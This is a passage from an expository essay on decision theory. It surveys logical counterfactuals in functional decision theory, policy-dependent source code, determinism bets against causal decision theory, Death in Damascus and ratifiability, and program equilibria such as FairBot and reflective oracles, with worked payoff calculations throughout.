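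The two requirements conflict. A computer can find the 1,000th digit of pi in a fraction of a second, but predicting a psychologist's forecast would take far longer. An agent that has thought long enough to understand the offer has therefore had time to compute the digit. Taylor considers it an open problem how an agent could do all the thinking needed to understand the offer without working out the digit.

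## What must differ for you to choose otherwise

A world in which a deterministic program returns a different output for the same input is as contradictory as one in which pi has different digits. This creates a difficulty for an agent that is itself a deterministic program and has read its own code. Jessica Taylor illustrated it in 2020 with a robot that learns its source code is A, then takes action X while feeling that it could have taken Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X. If it really could have taken Y, there should be a possible world with the same physics and the same code in which it does. But that world is contradictory, because A would return Y by assumption and X by calculation.

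This is a logical counterfactual, which philosophers usually call a counterpossible, and FDT seems to need one for every act except the one the agent will take. Yudkowsky and Soares compare evaluating one to asking how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem were false. Ideally, they would have an operation that takes any logical sentence and returns probabilities for a scenario in which it is true, but they don't know how to define one. Instead, they assume that the agent already has a graph showing which facts depend on which computations. Given this graph, changing the function's output is no harder than an ordinary causal intervention. The difficulty is in drawing the graph, which they call perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

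### The case for reasoning about the impossible

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that an account of good decisions can't do without such suppositions. Suppose that a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that does the same as it does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 1. A player who defects alone gets 3, and one who cooperates alone gets 0. Then

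Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The program should cooperate, but to determine this it must compute what its opponent would do if the program's own code returned something else. Soares and Fallenstein think such cases could arise in practice, for instance between an AI system and programmers who know its inner workings well enough to predict it with 90% accuracy.

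People seem able to reason this way. If every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve (P = NP), the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. This claim would still seem true if somebody proved that P and NP differ. But in formal logic, anything follows from a falsehood, so it would be equally valid to conclude that the cryptography would be fine.

Soares and Fallenstein do not know how to specify what would differ if an agent chose otherwise. The agent would need to recognise disguised copies of its own algorithm. It would also need to know how a change in its output would affect programs that never refer to it, such as one that relies on a rough model of its behaviour. They ask which laws of logic would fail if a program returned something it doesn't return, and concede that the question may be meaningless.

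Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, is more hopeful. Wolfgang Schwarz had worried that impossible suppositions break the rules of probability. Someone who supposes that a claim is both true and not true will give the claim and its negation a probability of 1 each, though the two should add up to 1. Kocurek answers that "not" in the agent's supposition can mean something different from the theorist's "not" in those rules. On this view, people who suppose something impossible reinterpret some of their words, and they find out what follows by looking at interpretations that make the supposition true. Kocurek admits that there are vastly many of these and that context determines which are reasonable. In Newcomb's problem, the dispute is over which interpretation to use, since the agent could reinterpret "my program returns 'two boxes'" in a way that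 changes the predictor's forecast or in a way that doesn't.

### No fact about what would have happened

Taylor proposed two ways to do without logical counterfactuals. One is counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, only the acts it takes and the observations it gets. Before the agent chooses, it doesn't know what it will do, so several acts are possible as far as it knows, and it can consider what each would imply.

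Her subjective implication decision theory turns this into a rule: take the act whose implications, according to your own beliefs, include the highest reward. She applies it to a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma in which an agent gets 10 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. The agent believes that it runs on a computer C, and that an identical computer C′ starts in the same state and receives the same inputs. It reasons as follows:

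1. If I cooperate, C cooperates, because I run on C.
2. C′ does whatever C does, so it cooperates too, and I get 10.
3. If I defect, both computers defect, and I get 1.

Taylor's agent therefore cooperates. A follower of CDT intervenes on what C does and leaves C′ as it was. Taylor's agent starts from "what I do", which its beliefs connect to both machines, and never supposes that identical computers behave differently. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it believes that the opaque box is full if and only if it will take only that box. Taking one box therefore implies that it gets $1,000,000, and taking both implies that it gets $1,000.

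Unlike shminux, Taylor doesn't deny that people choose. In her view, whether a choice is settled depends on one's perspective, just as a post that is unwritten on Monday can be finished by Friday. One critic replied that determinism is a claim about the whole universe, so if it is true, anyone who believed on Monday that the matter was open was wrong. The decision rule works either way, because it only requires that the agent not know what it will do.

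#### Where the rule falls short

Taylor's agent sometimes acts against what it would have wanted earlier. In her version of counterfactual mugging, the forecast comes before the coin toss. An agent that also chooses before the toss believes that deciding to pay implies a favourable forecast, so it decides to pay. Once it knows it has lost the toss, paying implies a loss and refusing implies none, so it refuses. Taylor confirmed that the agent would pay in XOR blackmail, and came to regard the theory as very similar to EDT. She suspected that fixing the inconsistency between earlier and later choices would require giving up the idea that an agent is one individual with a single sequence of observations and acts.

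The rule also relies on the "if" of formal logic, which makes it vulnerable to spurious proofs. Taylor suggested adding the chicken rule, and agreed with Abram Demski that doing so leads to the Troll Bridge problem.

Judging a choice afterwards raises a further problem. Once we know that an agent took the $5 bill, every statement of the form "if it took the $10, then..." is vacuously true, so we can no longer use such statements to say that it made a mistake. One commenter thought we could defer to whoever knows more, but here the person who knows more has fewer possibilities left to compare.

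Demski and Garrabrant are not satisfied with calling counterfactuals subjective either, because that doesn't explain how people invent useful ones. They also point out that a decision theorist can write down a problem with a hole in it for the agent, then try different agents in the hole. The agent is already in the hole and can't observe what would have happened to another one.

### A different choice means different code

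In Taylor's other proposal, the agent imagines the theorist's experiment. The same source code can't produce two different policies, so if the agent's policy were different, its source code would be different too. She calls this policy-dependent source code. If the robot were disposed to take Y on learning that its code was A, its code would have to be something else, say B, and it would never have learned that its code was A. The robot went wrong by keeping its observation fixed while imagining a different policy.

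This means giving up the assumption that what an agent has seen so far can't depend on what it does later. Nothing travels back in time, but if the robot's code were B, its programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor expects this chain of causes to start with different random events, different initial conditions or different laws of physics.

Kocurek makes a similar suggestion about FDT. We can read "the agent's algorithm" as a description that picks out different algorithms in different worlds, much as "the winner of the election" picks out different people. To suppose that the agent's algorithm returns Y is then to suppose that the agent runs some algorithm that returns Y, which is possible. He thinks this reading suits most people, who have no idea what their algorithm is, and that it still gives FDT's usual verdicts. But an agent still has to suppose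 something impossible if it is certain that it would run the same algorithm whatever that algorithm returned. Kocurek thinks artificial agents with access to their code might be like this. On Taylor's view, they should give up that certainty.

Her proposal also deals with spurious proofs. An agent with code A may prove that A returns X, but it doesn't follow that taking Y leads to disaster, because the agent believes that if it took Y, its code would not be A. So it doesn't need the chicken rule. Whether it could cross Demski's bridge depends on which code it imagines having. For example, if it imagines A with a special exception added, the troll might count that as a bad reason for crossing.

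#### The lucky agent who goes right

Something still has to determine which code the agent imagines in place of its own. Demski's objection is that the most probable world in which the agent has different code may be very unlike the actual one. Suppose that it has gone left or right many times, and that left has always paid 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine an agent that would go right in spite of this experience. Agents like that may mostly come from worlds where such a history is rare and where going right usually pays far more, perhaps 100. Even if only 10% of them come from such worlds, and the rest get 5 for going right, the agent will estimate the value of going right as

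0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5

This is more than the 10 it gets for going left, so it goes right and collects 5.

It also wouldn't necessarily learn better. Demski imagines an agent with a built-in exception: after ten turns, it goes right whenever it has gone right on a tenth of its turns or fewer. If some of the worlds that produce this agent are very rewarding, the real agent will want to turn out to be that agent. So each time its own share of right turns falls to a tenth, it goes right again, and it never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski admits that he was not rigorous about how such an agent might reason.

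Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are at least as strange. Suppose the agent's code maximises some quantity, and going left obviously gives more of it. If the agent goes right, then either going right really does maximise that quantity, the agent is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser. Someone who keeps the code fixed has to accept the first explanation, which Taylor finds the hardest to imagine. She also conceded that her proposal resembles EDT in the smoking lesion problem, because it treats "what sort of agent I am" as a consequence of the agent's policy.

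This is a fair point against logical counterfactuals, but it doesn't answer Demski. He objected that the rewards in a remote world are a poor guide to what the agent should do in the actual world, however easy the remote world is to imagine. Another commenter proposed changing as little as possible, by imagining code exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. This keeps the rewards realistic, but the code no longer matches the account of how the programmers wrote it. If the agent adjusts that history too, it moves back toward the remote worlds Demski objected to. By the end of the exchange Demski found the proposal more plausible, but he still expected it to fail for this reason. Taylor claimed only that the theory didn't start from a contradiction, not that it was finished.

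### Bets on the past and the laws

Philosophers have run into the same difficulty with determinism. If the laws of nature are deterministic, then the laws and the state of the world in the distant past together settle what you will do. Under CDT, you should hold fixed whatever you can't influence, which includes both the past and the laws. But if you hold both fixed, there is only one thing you can do. *Decision-making under determinism* explains that facts outside your control can logically imply a fact within your control.

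So if you suppose that you act differently, the past or the laws must also differ. In David Lewis's standard account, the past stays the same until shortly before the act, and then a small "miracle" breaks the actual laws. In a rival account, the laws stay the same and the past is slightly different all the way back.

Arif Ahmed devised bets that punish followers of CDT for this. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a version in which you are certain of determinism and must either raise your arm or keep it down. The payoffs are:

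| | The past and the laws settle that you keep your arm down | The past and the laws settle that you raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You have no influence over which column is correct. If p is your probability for the first column, the values under CDT are

Raise it: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Keep it down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising your arm is worth $9 more than keeping it down, whatever p is. But nobody can win the $10, because they would have to raise an arm that the past and the laws had determined would stay down. Anyone who raises an arm loses $1 and anyone who doesn't gains $1, so under EDT you keep your arm down.

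Followers of CDT who accept Lewis's miracles choose wrongly in this bet. Those who keep the laws fixed and vary the past choose correctly, but they go wrong in a similar bet that Kment describes, where the proposition concerns what the laws imply about the actual state of the world yesterday.

Another of Ahmed's bets involves no predictions about you. You are confident that some deterministic theory is true, and you get $1 for correctly answering whether it is. Suppose the theory is true and you say so. On Lewis's account, if you had denied it, a miracle would have broken the laws, the theory would have been false, and you would still have been right. So under CDT, denying the theory is never worse than affirming it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, point out that someone following CDT should deny Newtonian physics however sure of it they are.

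#### Two answers that don't fit together

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no choice of weights will remove the conflict. In his first problem, you think a deterministic theory D is probably true. You endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. You care only about being right, so surely you should raise your hand.

In his second problem, H is the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, implies that you will raise your hand. You strongly want H to be true and slightly prefer to keep your hand down. You can't influence H, so by the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, you should keep your hand down.

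Now take any theory that ranks acts by the sum of P(W if A) × U(W), as EDT and CDT both do. If it gives the obvious answer to the first problem, then

P(H if you raise it) ≥ P(D if you raise it) > P(not D if you don't) ≥ P(H if you don't)

The first inequality holds because, if D is true and you raise your hand, the world in 1900 must have been in a state that would lead to your raising it. The second must hold for endorsing D to be the better bet. The third holds because, if H is true and your hand stays down, D must be false. So H is more probable on the supposition that you raise your hand. If you care enough about H, then according to the theory you should raise your hand in the second problem too.

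Somebody drawn to both answers must give up one of them or abandon this form of expected utility. *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* finds a serious drawback in each of three responses open to causal decision theorists. They can assume, against the evidence, that nothing has settled the present choice. They can give up the reasoning that supports taking two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Or they can let impossible outcomes count, and lose Ahmed's bets.

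James Joyce makes the assumption for one version of the bet on the past. He argues that if the past and the laws leave you only one option, you aren't really choosing, so you should evaluate your options as if more than one were open to you. Kment objects with another bet. Suppose you are nearly certain that determinism is true. Betting on it wins you $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it wins you $1 if it is false and loses you $1,000,000 if it is true. By Joyce's reasoning, you should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against it to win $1.

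Others blame the standard account of "if". McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, notes that the truth of a claim about what would have happened depends on the conversation. When Fred is standing on the edge of a roof, we can say that he would have died if he had jumped. A friend who knows that he isn't suicidal can reply that he would have jumped only if there had been a net below, and so would have lived. McNamara keeps CDT and makes it sensitive to these changes in context. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT against Elga by treating the laws as a kind of predictor. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, offers an account in which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. One proposal that Williamson and Sandgren consider does this with impossible worlds, which raises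 the same problem for physics that Taylor's robot had with logic.

### Kment's combination of EDT and CDT

Kment thinks that causal decision theorists have misunderstood why causes matter. Suppose that the world will improve tomorrow if either you or Mary presses a button today, and that you are certain Mary will press hers this evening. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement. But if you only care that the world improves, you have no reason to press it, because the world will improve anyway. So Kment thinks you should ask how things will turn out if you do an act, rather than what the act would cause. In answering, you should hold fixed all the facts that your decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. Considering worlds where those facts differ is wishful thinking.

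Sometimes those facts rule out an act, leaving no such world to consider. Kment therefore evaluates each act on the assumption that the facts allow it. In the bet on the past, the facts allow you to raise your arm only if they settle that you will, so raising it is worth −$1. By the same reasoning, keeping it down is worth $1.

From this he derives a general formula:

U(A) = w × EDT(A) + (1 − w) × CDT(A)

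Here w is the probability that the unaffected facts settle whether you do A, given that they allow A. EDT(A) is the value of A under EDT assuming they settle it, and CDT(A) is its value under CDT assuming they don't.

Newcomb's problem shows how the formula works. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. Suppose also that the unaffected facts have a 1/4 probability of requiring you to take one box, a 1/4 probability of requiring you to take two, and a 1/2 probability of leaving the choice open. To evaluate taking one box, you exclude the case in which the facts require two. Rescaling the remaining probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2 to sum to 1 gives 1/3 and 2/3, so w is 1/3. It is also 1/3 for taking two boxes.

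| | If the facts settle the choice (EDT) | If they leave it open (CDT) | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $500,000 | $663,333 |
| Two boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 | $337,667 |

You should take one box, and with these figures that holds as long as the probability that the facts settle your choice is above about 0.2%. Kment accepts the causal argument for taking two boxes when you are sure that your choice is open. But few people can be that sure, so he offers little help to causal decision theorists who want to avoid the problem raised by Ahmed's bets while still taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem.

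#### A sudden jump

Critics find it implausible that so much depends on whether the facts completely settle a choice. Suppose you are certain that the past gives one of your two acts a 99% chance, then revise this to 99.9% and to 99.99%. The two options remain worth $500,000 and $501,000. Once you become certain that the past settles your act, their values change to $990,000 and $11,000.

Kment replies that the jump follows from evaluating each act on the assumption that it is possible. If the past leaves you a 0.01% chance of taking one box, that act is possible, so you learn nothing about the predictor's forecast from the assumption. If the past settles your act, you can take one box only if you will, and in that case the forecast was probably favourable. Even with this explanation, people who find it absurd that 0.01% should matter so much may take the jump as a reason to reject the assumption.

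#### Denying what you believe

Kment's theory can also imply that you should deny a theory you think is true. In his example, there are three blackboards, one of which carries a true message. You have to say whether a deterministic theory L is true, and you want to be right.

| Message | Probability |
|---|---|
| L is true, and the past and the laws settle that you will deny it | 60% |
| L is true, and the past and the laws settle that you will assert it | 10% |
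| L is false, and your answer is open | 30% |

L has a probability of 70%. But when you evaluate asserting L, you have to set aside the cases with the first message, because that message rules out asserting it. This leaves 40% of the probability. L is true in 10 of those 40 percentage points, so asserting it has a 1/4 chance of being right. When you evaluate denying L, you set aside the cases with the second message, which leaves 90%. L is false in 30 of those 90 percentage points, so denying it has a 1/3 chance of being right. Kment concludes that you should deny L.

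He finds this plausible on reflection, and argues that betting on the more probable claim is not always wise. Suppose raising your arm counts as a bet that the past and the laws settle that you will keep it down. However probable that is beforehand, you lose the bet by making it. This is an exception to the rule, but the blackboard case is a less convincing one, because asserting L does not make it false. Elga lists Kment's theory among those that give up two-boxing in his second problem. The blackboard case shows that the theory can also give up the obvious answer to his first problem.

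## Loops between agents that predict one another

Ahmed's bets cause trouble for followers of CDT when the past and the laws of nature determine what they will do. A good enough predictor can cause similar trouble without determinism. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper adapted from literature in 1978. A man in Damascus has an appointment with Death at midnight. He can stay or travel to Aleppo, and he will escape if Death goes to the other city. He knows that Death is good at predicting where he will be.

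Suppose that survival is worth 1,000 to him, the journey costs 1, and Death's forecasts are 99% accurate whichever city he chooses:

Stay: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

Leave: 0.99 × −1 + 0.01 × 999 = 9

World counting and EDT both give these figures. So does FDT, because Death's forecast depends on the man's decision function. He should stay, because he will almost certainly die in either city and staying saves him the fare.

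Under CDT, nothing he does now affects where Death is going. If d is the probability that Death goes to Aleppo, then

Stay: 1,000d

Leave: 1,000(1 − d) − 1

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes comes out ahead whatever the corresponding probability is. Here leaving is better if d is below 0.4995 and staying is better if d is above it. The man therefore needs an estimate of d, and his best evidence is what he expects himself to do:

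| What he expects to do | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 989 |
| Leave | 990 | 9 |

When he expects to stay, he would rather leave, and when he expects to leave, he would rather stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this decision instability, and takes it to show that CDT needs extending, not that the theory is false.

### Ratifiable decisions

One way to extend causal decision theory is to ask whether an agent would still favour a choice after making it. Richard Jeffrey called a decision ratifiable if the chosen act has the highest expected utility under the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it.

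In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to take only the opaque box is 99% sure that it is full. Holding that probability fixed, she values the opaque box at $990,000 and both boxes at $991,000, so her decision is not ratifiable. Someone who has decided to take both boxes values them at $11,000 and the opaque box alone at $10,000, so that decision is ratifiable. Jeffrey used this test to make EDT agree with CDT, but later conceded that it does not always do so. James Joyce argues that the reasons for caring about ratifiability are causal anyway. The test does look causal, since it holds the contents of the box fixed while comparing the two acts.

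A decision can also differ from the act it selects. Driving through a flooded road may be the quickest way home, but deciding to try it may be unwise if the water could swamp the car. Some causal decision theorists therefore apply the test to the act itself, by asking whether it would maximise expected utility given that the agent does it.

Neither act is ratifiable in Damascus, so the test rejects both and does not say which to choose. One proposal, which Gallow has defended, is to measure how far each act is from being ratifiable. With two options, the degree of ratifiability of A is the value of A minus the value of B, both calculated on the assumption that the agent does A:

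Stay: 10 − 989 = −979

Leave: 9 − 990 = −981

Staying does slightly better, so the man stays. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing scores −$1,000 and two-boxing scores +$1,000. A causal decision theorist can therefore agree with world counting in Damascus and still take both boxes. Jack Spencer objects that in some problems this rule forbids an option that the agent will take and that has better prospects than any other once we know she takes it.

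### Deliberating to a fixed point

Brian Skyrms and Ellery Eells studied the changes of mind as a process. The man uses his current probabilities to value both acts, shifts some probability towards the better one, and repeats. If x is his probability of leaving, then

d = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.98x

When x is 0.4, leaving is worth 597 and staying 402, so x rises. When x is 0.6, leaving is worth 401 and staying 598, so x falls. If he adjusts in small enough steps, he settles where the two acts are equally valuable, at about 499.5 each. There x is about 0.4995, just below one half because of the cost of the journey. This is a fixed point, a set of probabilities for choices that stays the same when everyone responds to it.

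Whether he really has an even chance of surviving depends on what Death can foresee. If Death cannot predict a fair coin toss, a man who lets one decide will survive half the time, for an average of 499.5. Tossing the coin is then ratifiable, and a world counter who adds it to his options will prefer it too. But if Death predicts the toss as accurately as he predicts everything else, the man dies 99 times in 100, his average is about 9.5, and CDT has overestimated his prospects more than fiftyfold.

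Philosophers also disagree about what the fixed point implies he should do. He has to choose one city, and once he has, he will wish he had chosen the other. Frank Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the rationality of his choice, but Joyce disagrees. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both views because they think deliberation should settle on an option rather than a set of probabilities.

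A similar difficulty can arise without a predictor. In Andy Egan's example, an assassin deciding whether to shoot knows that pulling the trigger is evidence of a brain lesion that ruins her aim. Egan objects that CDT ignores this evidence and recommends shooting. If she takes the evidence into account, she expects to miss once she decides to shoot, but has reason to think her aim is good if she decides not to.

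### Two world counters

If the predictor is also a player, both players can face this instability. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If each is good at predicting the other, showing heads gives player 1 reason to think that player 2 is showing tails, and so to wish she had shown tails herself. Showing heads and showing tails are both unratifiable, but tossing the coin is ratifiable for both players. The two tosses form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. A Nash equilibrium is the usual solution in game theory, and it is a fixed point for several players at once.

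In the 2018 discussion of world counting, Jessica Taylor put a different game to shminux. Two players each choose 0 or 1. If x1 and x2 are their choices, then

Player 1 gets 9·x2 − x1

Player 2 gets 10·x1 − x2

Choosing 1 costs a player 1 and gives the other player 9 or 10:

| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 9 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | −1 | 10 |
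| 1, 1 | 8 | 9 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Taylor made the payoffs unequal so that the players could not reason, as exact copies can, that both will do the same. She then supposed that both players were world counters. Player 1 has to simulate player 2 to find out what happens if she chooses 0. Player 2 has to simulate player 1 for the same reason, so neither simulation ever finishes.

Shminux answered that listing worlds does not require simulating anyone, and wrote out the same four worlds and payoffs. He then let the players randomise, which creates infinitely many worlds. He said one of these would have the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player minds what the other does.

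This game has no such world. Whatever player 2 does, player 1 gets 1 more by choosing 0 than by choosing 1, and likewise for player 2. So 0 strictly dominates 1 for both players, and a player who gives 1 any positive probability could do better by lowering it. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 with certainty. The players still care what happens there, since player 1 would gain 9 if player 2 switched to 1, and both would prefer the outcome where both choose 1.

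Shminux is right that a list of four rough worlds contains no loop. But he also says that we need to know more about the players before we can give the worlds probabilities, and the probabilities decide everything. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will make the same choice as she does with probability m, whichever choice that is:

Choose 1: 9m − 1

Choose 0: 9(1 − m)

She should choose 1 if m is above 5/9. For player 2 the threshold is 0.55. Two world counters who both put m at 0.6 will therefore get 8 and 9, while two who think their choices are independent will get nothing. To work out m, each has to know how the other reasons, and the other is trying to work out the same thing, so there is still a regress, but now in setting the weights rather than in listing the worlds.

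When Taylor asked what two world counters would do, shminux replied that there is no such agent. He added that a player who picks the equilibrium strategy maximises her expected utility whatever the other player is like. This holds only if the other player's choice is independent of hers. For example, against someone who matches her choice 90% of the time, her expected utility is 0.9 if she chooses 0 and 7.1 if she chooses 1.

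### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Tennenholtz described a setting in which this link between choices arises because players submit programs that receive each other's source code. Each program then returns an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

Suppose both players submit a program that returns 1 if the other program is an exact copy of it, and 0 otherwise. In Taylor's game they get 8 and 9, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 0. A follower of CDT can accept this reasoning, because her choice of program binds her and causes the other program to return 1 or 0.

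Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could achieve with independent strategies, as long as each gets at least what the others could hold her down to, which is 0 in this game. Reading each other's code therefore makes the cooperative payoffs of 1, 1 possible, but it doesn't rule out 0, 0. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that programs that ignore each other and always play an ordinary equilibrium are also in equilibrium here.

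Checking for exact copies is also fragile. If one player adds a comment to her program, or writes it in a different language, both programs return 0. Analysing the other program's behaviour would be more robust, but it is hard. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the leading entries in a 2013 tournament of such programs ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament gave every program a safe way to simulate its opponent.

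### Stopping the simulation at random

Simulation brings back the regress, and Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to end it. Adapted to Taylor's game, his program does the following:

1. With a small probability ε, return 1.
2. Otherwise, run the other player's program against this one and return whatever it returns.

If both players submit this program, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on. But each program has a probability ε of stopping the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. It contains 1/ε programs on average, including the first, or 100 if ε is 1%. The last program returns 1 and the others copy its output, so both players choose 1.

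The random step also selects a fixed point. If r1 and r2 are the probabilities that the two programs return 1, then

r1 = ε + (1 − ε) × r2

r2 = ε + (1 − ε) × r1

The only solution is r1 = r2 = 1. If ε were zero, any equal values of r1 and r2 would solve the equations, and the programs would never stop.

To see whether cheating pays, suppose that player 2 submits a program that returns 1 with probability r. It can't tell whether it is running for real or inside a simulation, so player 1's program copies the same r, and player 2 gets

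10 × [ε + (1 − ε)r] − r = 10ε + (9 − 10ε)r

This rises with r if ε is below 0.9. If ε is 1%, always returning 0 earns player 2 only 0.1, compared with 9 for cooperating. For player 1, the figures are 0.09 and 8. Oesterheld's program loses a little to a cheat because it still returns 1 with probability ε. A smaller ε reduces that loss but lengthens the chain, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times as a drawback of the method. The program also never finishes if its opponent runs forever.

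#### More than two players

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that the method can fail with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This is more than one whenever ε is below one half, so the process may grow forever.

Simulating only one of the others, picked at random, does not always work either. In their example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everybody 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. A lone defector gets 11 if nobody reacts, 8 if player 1 punishes him, and 5 if player 1 punishes him and the remaining player also defects. So deterring player 2 requires player 3 to defect in response, in addition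 to player 1's punishment. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees him defect, she can't tell whether he defected first or was punishing player 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many steps of simulation come before the real choice. Each program simulates all the players at the earlier steps, passing on a shortened sequence, so the simulations always end. The result resembles a simulated repeated game in which the programs can detect who defected first. With shared randomness, these programs can reach any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than the others could limit her to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, simulation can't reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can. Exactly which payoffs it can reach is an open question.

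In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), players can jointly simulate their situation, including the simulations they would run inside it. This is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less. Such games have many equilibria, but some are worse than any equilibrium of the original game. The paper predicts that people would use joint simulation only if each expected to gain from it. The method requires that agents cannot tell a simulation from reality and can demonstrate this to each other.

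### Cooperating by proof

A program can also predict its opponent without running it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other whenever k is large enough. If a short enough proof of their cooperation exists, they find it and cooperate, so a proof that they cooperate would make it true that they do. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. It is easy to expect them to defect instead, since each needs proof that the other will cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

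Löb's theorem in its usual form does not limit the length of proofs, so Critch proved a version that does. Suppose f(k) grows fast enough, and one can show, for every k, that if a claim about k has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then it is true. The claim is then provable for every k above some threshold. For an efficient proof system, f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. FairBot's limit is k itself, which grows much faster.

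Critch shows that any two programs, however different, cooperate if each can be proved to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if both search far enough. Each program's search limit must also grow with the length of the other's code, somewhat faster than the length itself. Unlike Oesterheld's program, FairBot never cooperates with a defector if its proof system is sound, because it can't prove that a defector will cooperate.

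The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so an agent that searches for proofs about its opponent soon cannot try them all. Critch's theorem guarantees that a threshold for k exists, but not that it is small. Cooper and colleagues add that if the opponent is something like a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what it will do. Simulating such an opponent only requires running it.

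Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, asks whether these different kinds of program cooperate with each other. One can work out the answer for the two simple programs described here. Let P be the claim that Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate with FairBot. If FairBot finds a proof of P, it cooperates. Oesterheld's program then either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so P is true. By the same argument as before, P is provable, and both programs cooperate if FairBot searches long enough.

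Both programs also cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although they could safely defect against it. In episode 49 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), an interview about program equilibrium, Oesterheld discusses how to avoid this.

Critch concludes that classical game theory and CDT are inadequate for programs that reason about each other's code. A program benefits because its opponent predicted its output before the program returned it, much as a one-boxer benefits from a forecast of their choice. A defender of CDT can reply, as she does in Newcomb's problem, that it was rational to submit FairBot and would be rational to defect if one still could after the other program had finished. However, FairBot cannot change its output at that point.

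### Reflective oracles

The two methods above end the regress for particular programs. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a more general tool, which Taylor helped construct three years before her exchange with shminux. The paper starts with two deterministic programs that play Matching Pennies, have unlimited computing power and know each other's code. If each could predict the other, player 1 would match player 2's coin and player 2 would avoid matching player 1's, which is impossible. A halting oracle, like the one Slepnev gave his agent, doesn't help, because it can predict ordinary programs but not programs that use a halting oracle themselves.

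A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. It always answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

This exception prevents contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it has more than a 50% chance of returning 1, then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always return 0, making the answer wrong. If it always said no, the program would always return 1, and the answer would again be wrong. But the oracle can say yes half the time. The program then returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem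 to prove that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently at once.

#### What players with an oracle do

A follower of CDT can now choose without simulating anyone. Suppose that u(1) and u(0) are the utilities of her two options, on a scale from 0 to 1. She describes a program E that works these out, with the other player's program included in its model of the world, and returns 1 with probability

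[u(1) − u(0) + 1] / 2

On average, this is above one half exactly when option 1 is better. She asks the oracle whether E has more than a 50% chance of returning 1, and follows the answer. She always finishes, because she never runs E and calls the oracle only once.

In Taylor's game, player 1's payoffs range from −1 to 9. When these are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, choosing 1 lowers her payoff by 0.1, and E returns 1 with probability 0.45. For player 2 the probability is 5/11. Both are below one half, so the oracle must return "no" for both players, and they choose 0, 0. This ends the regress, but at the outcome both players like less.

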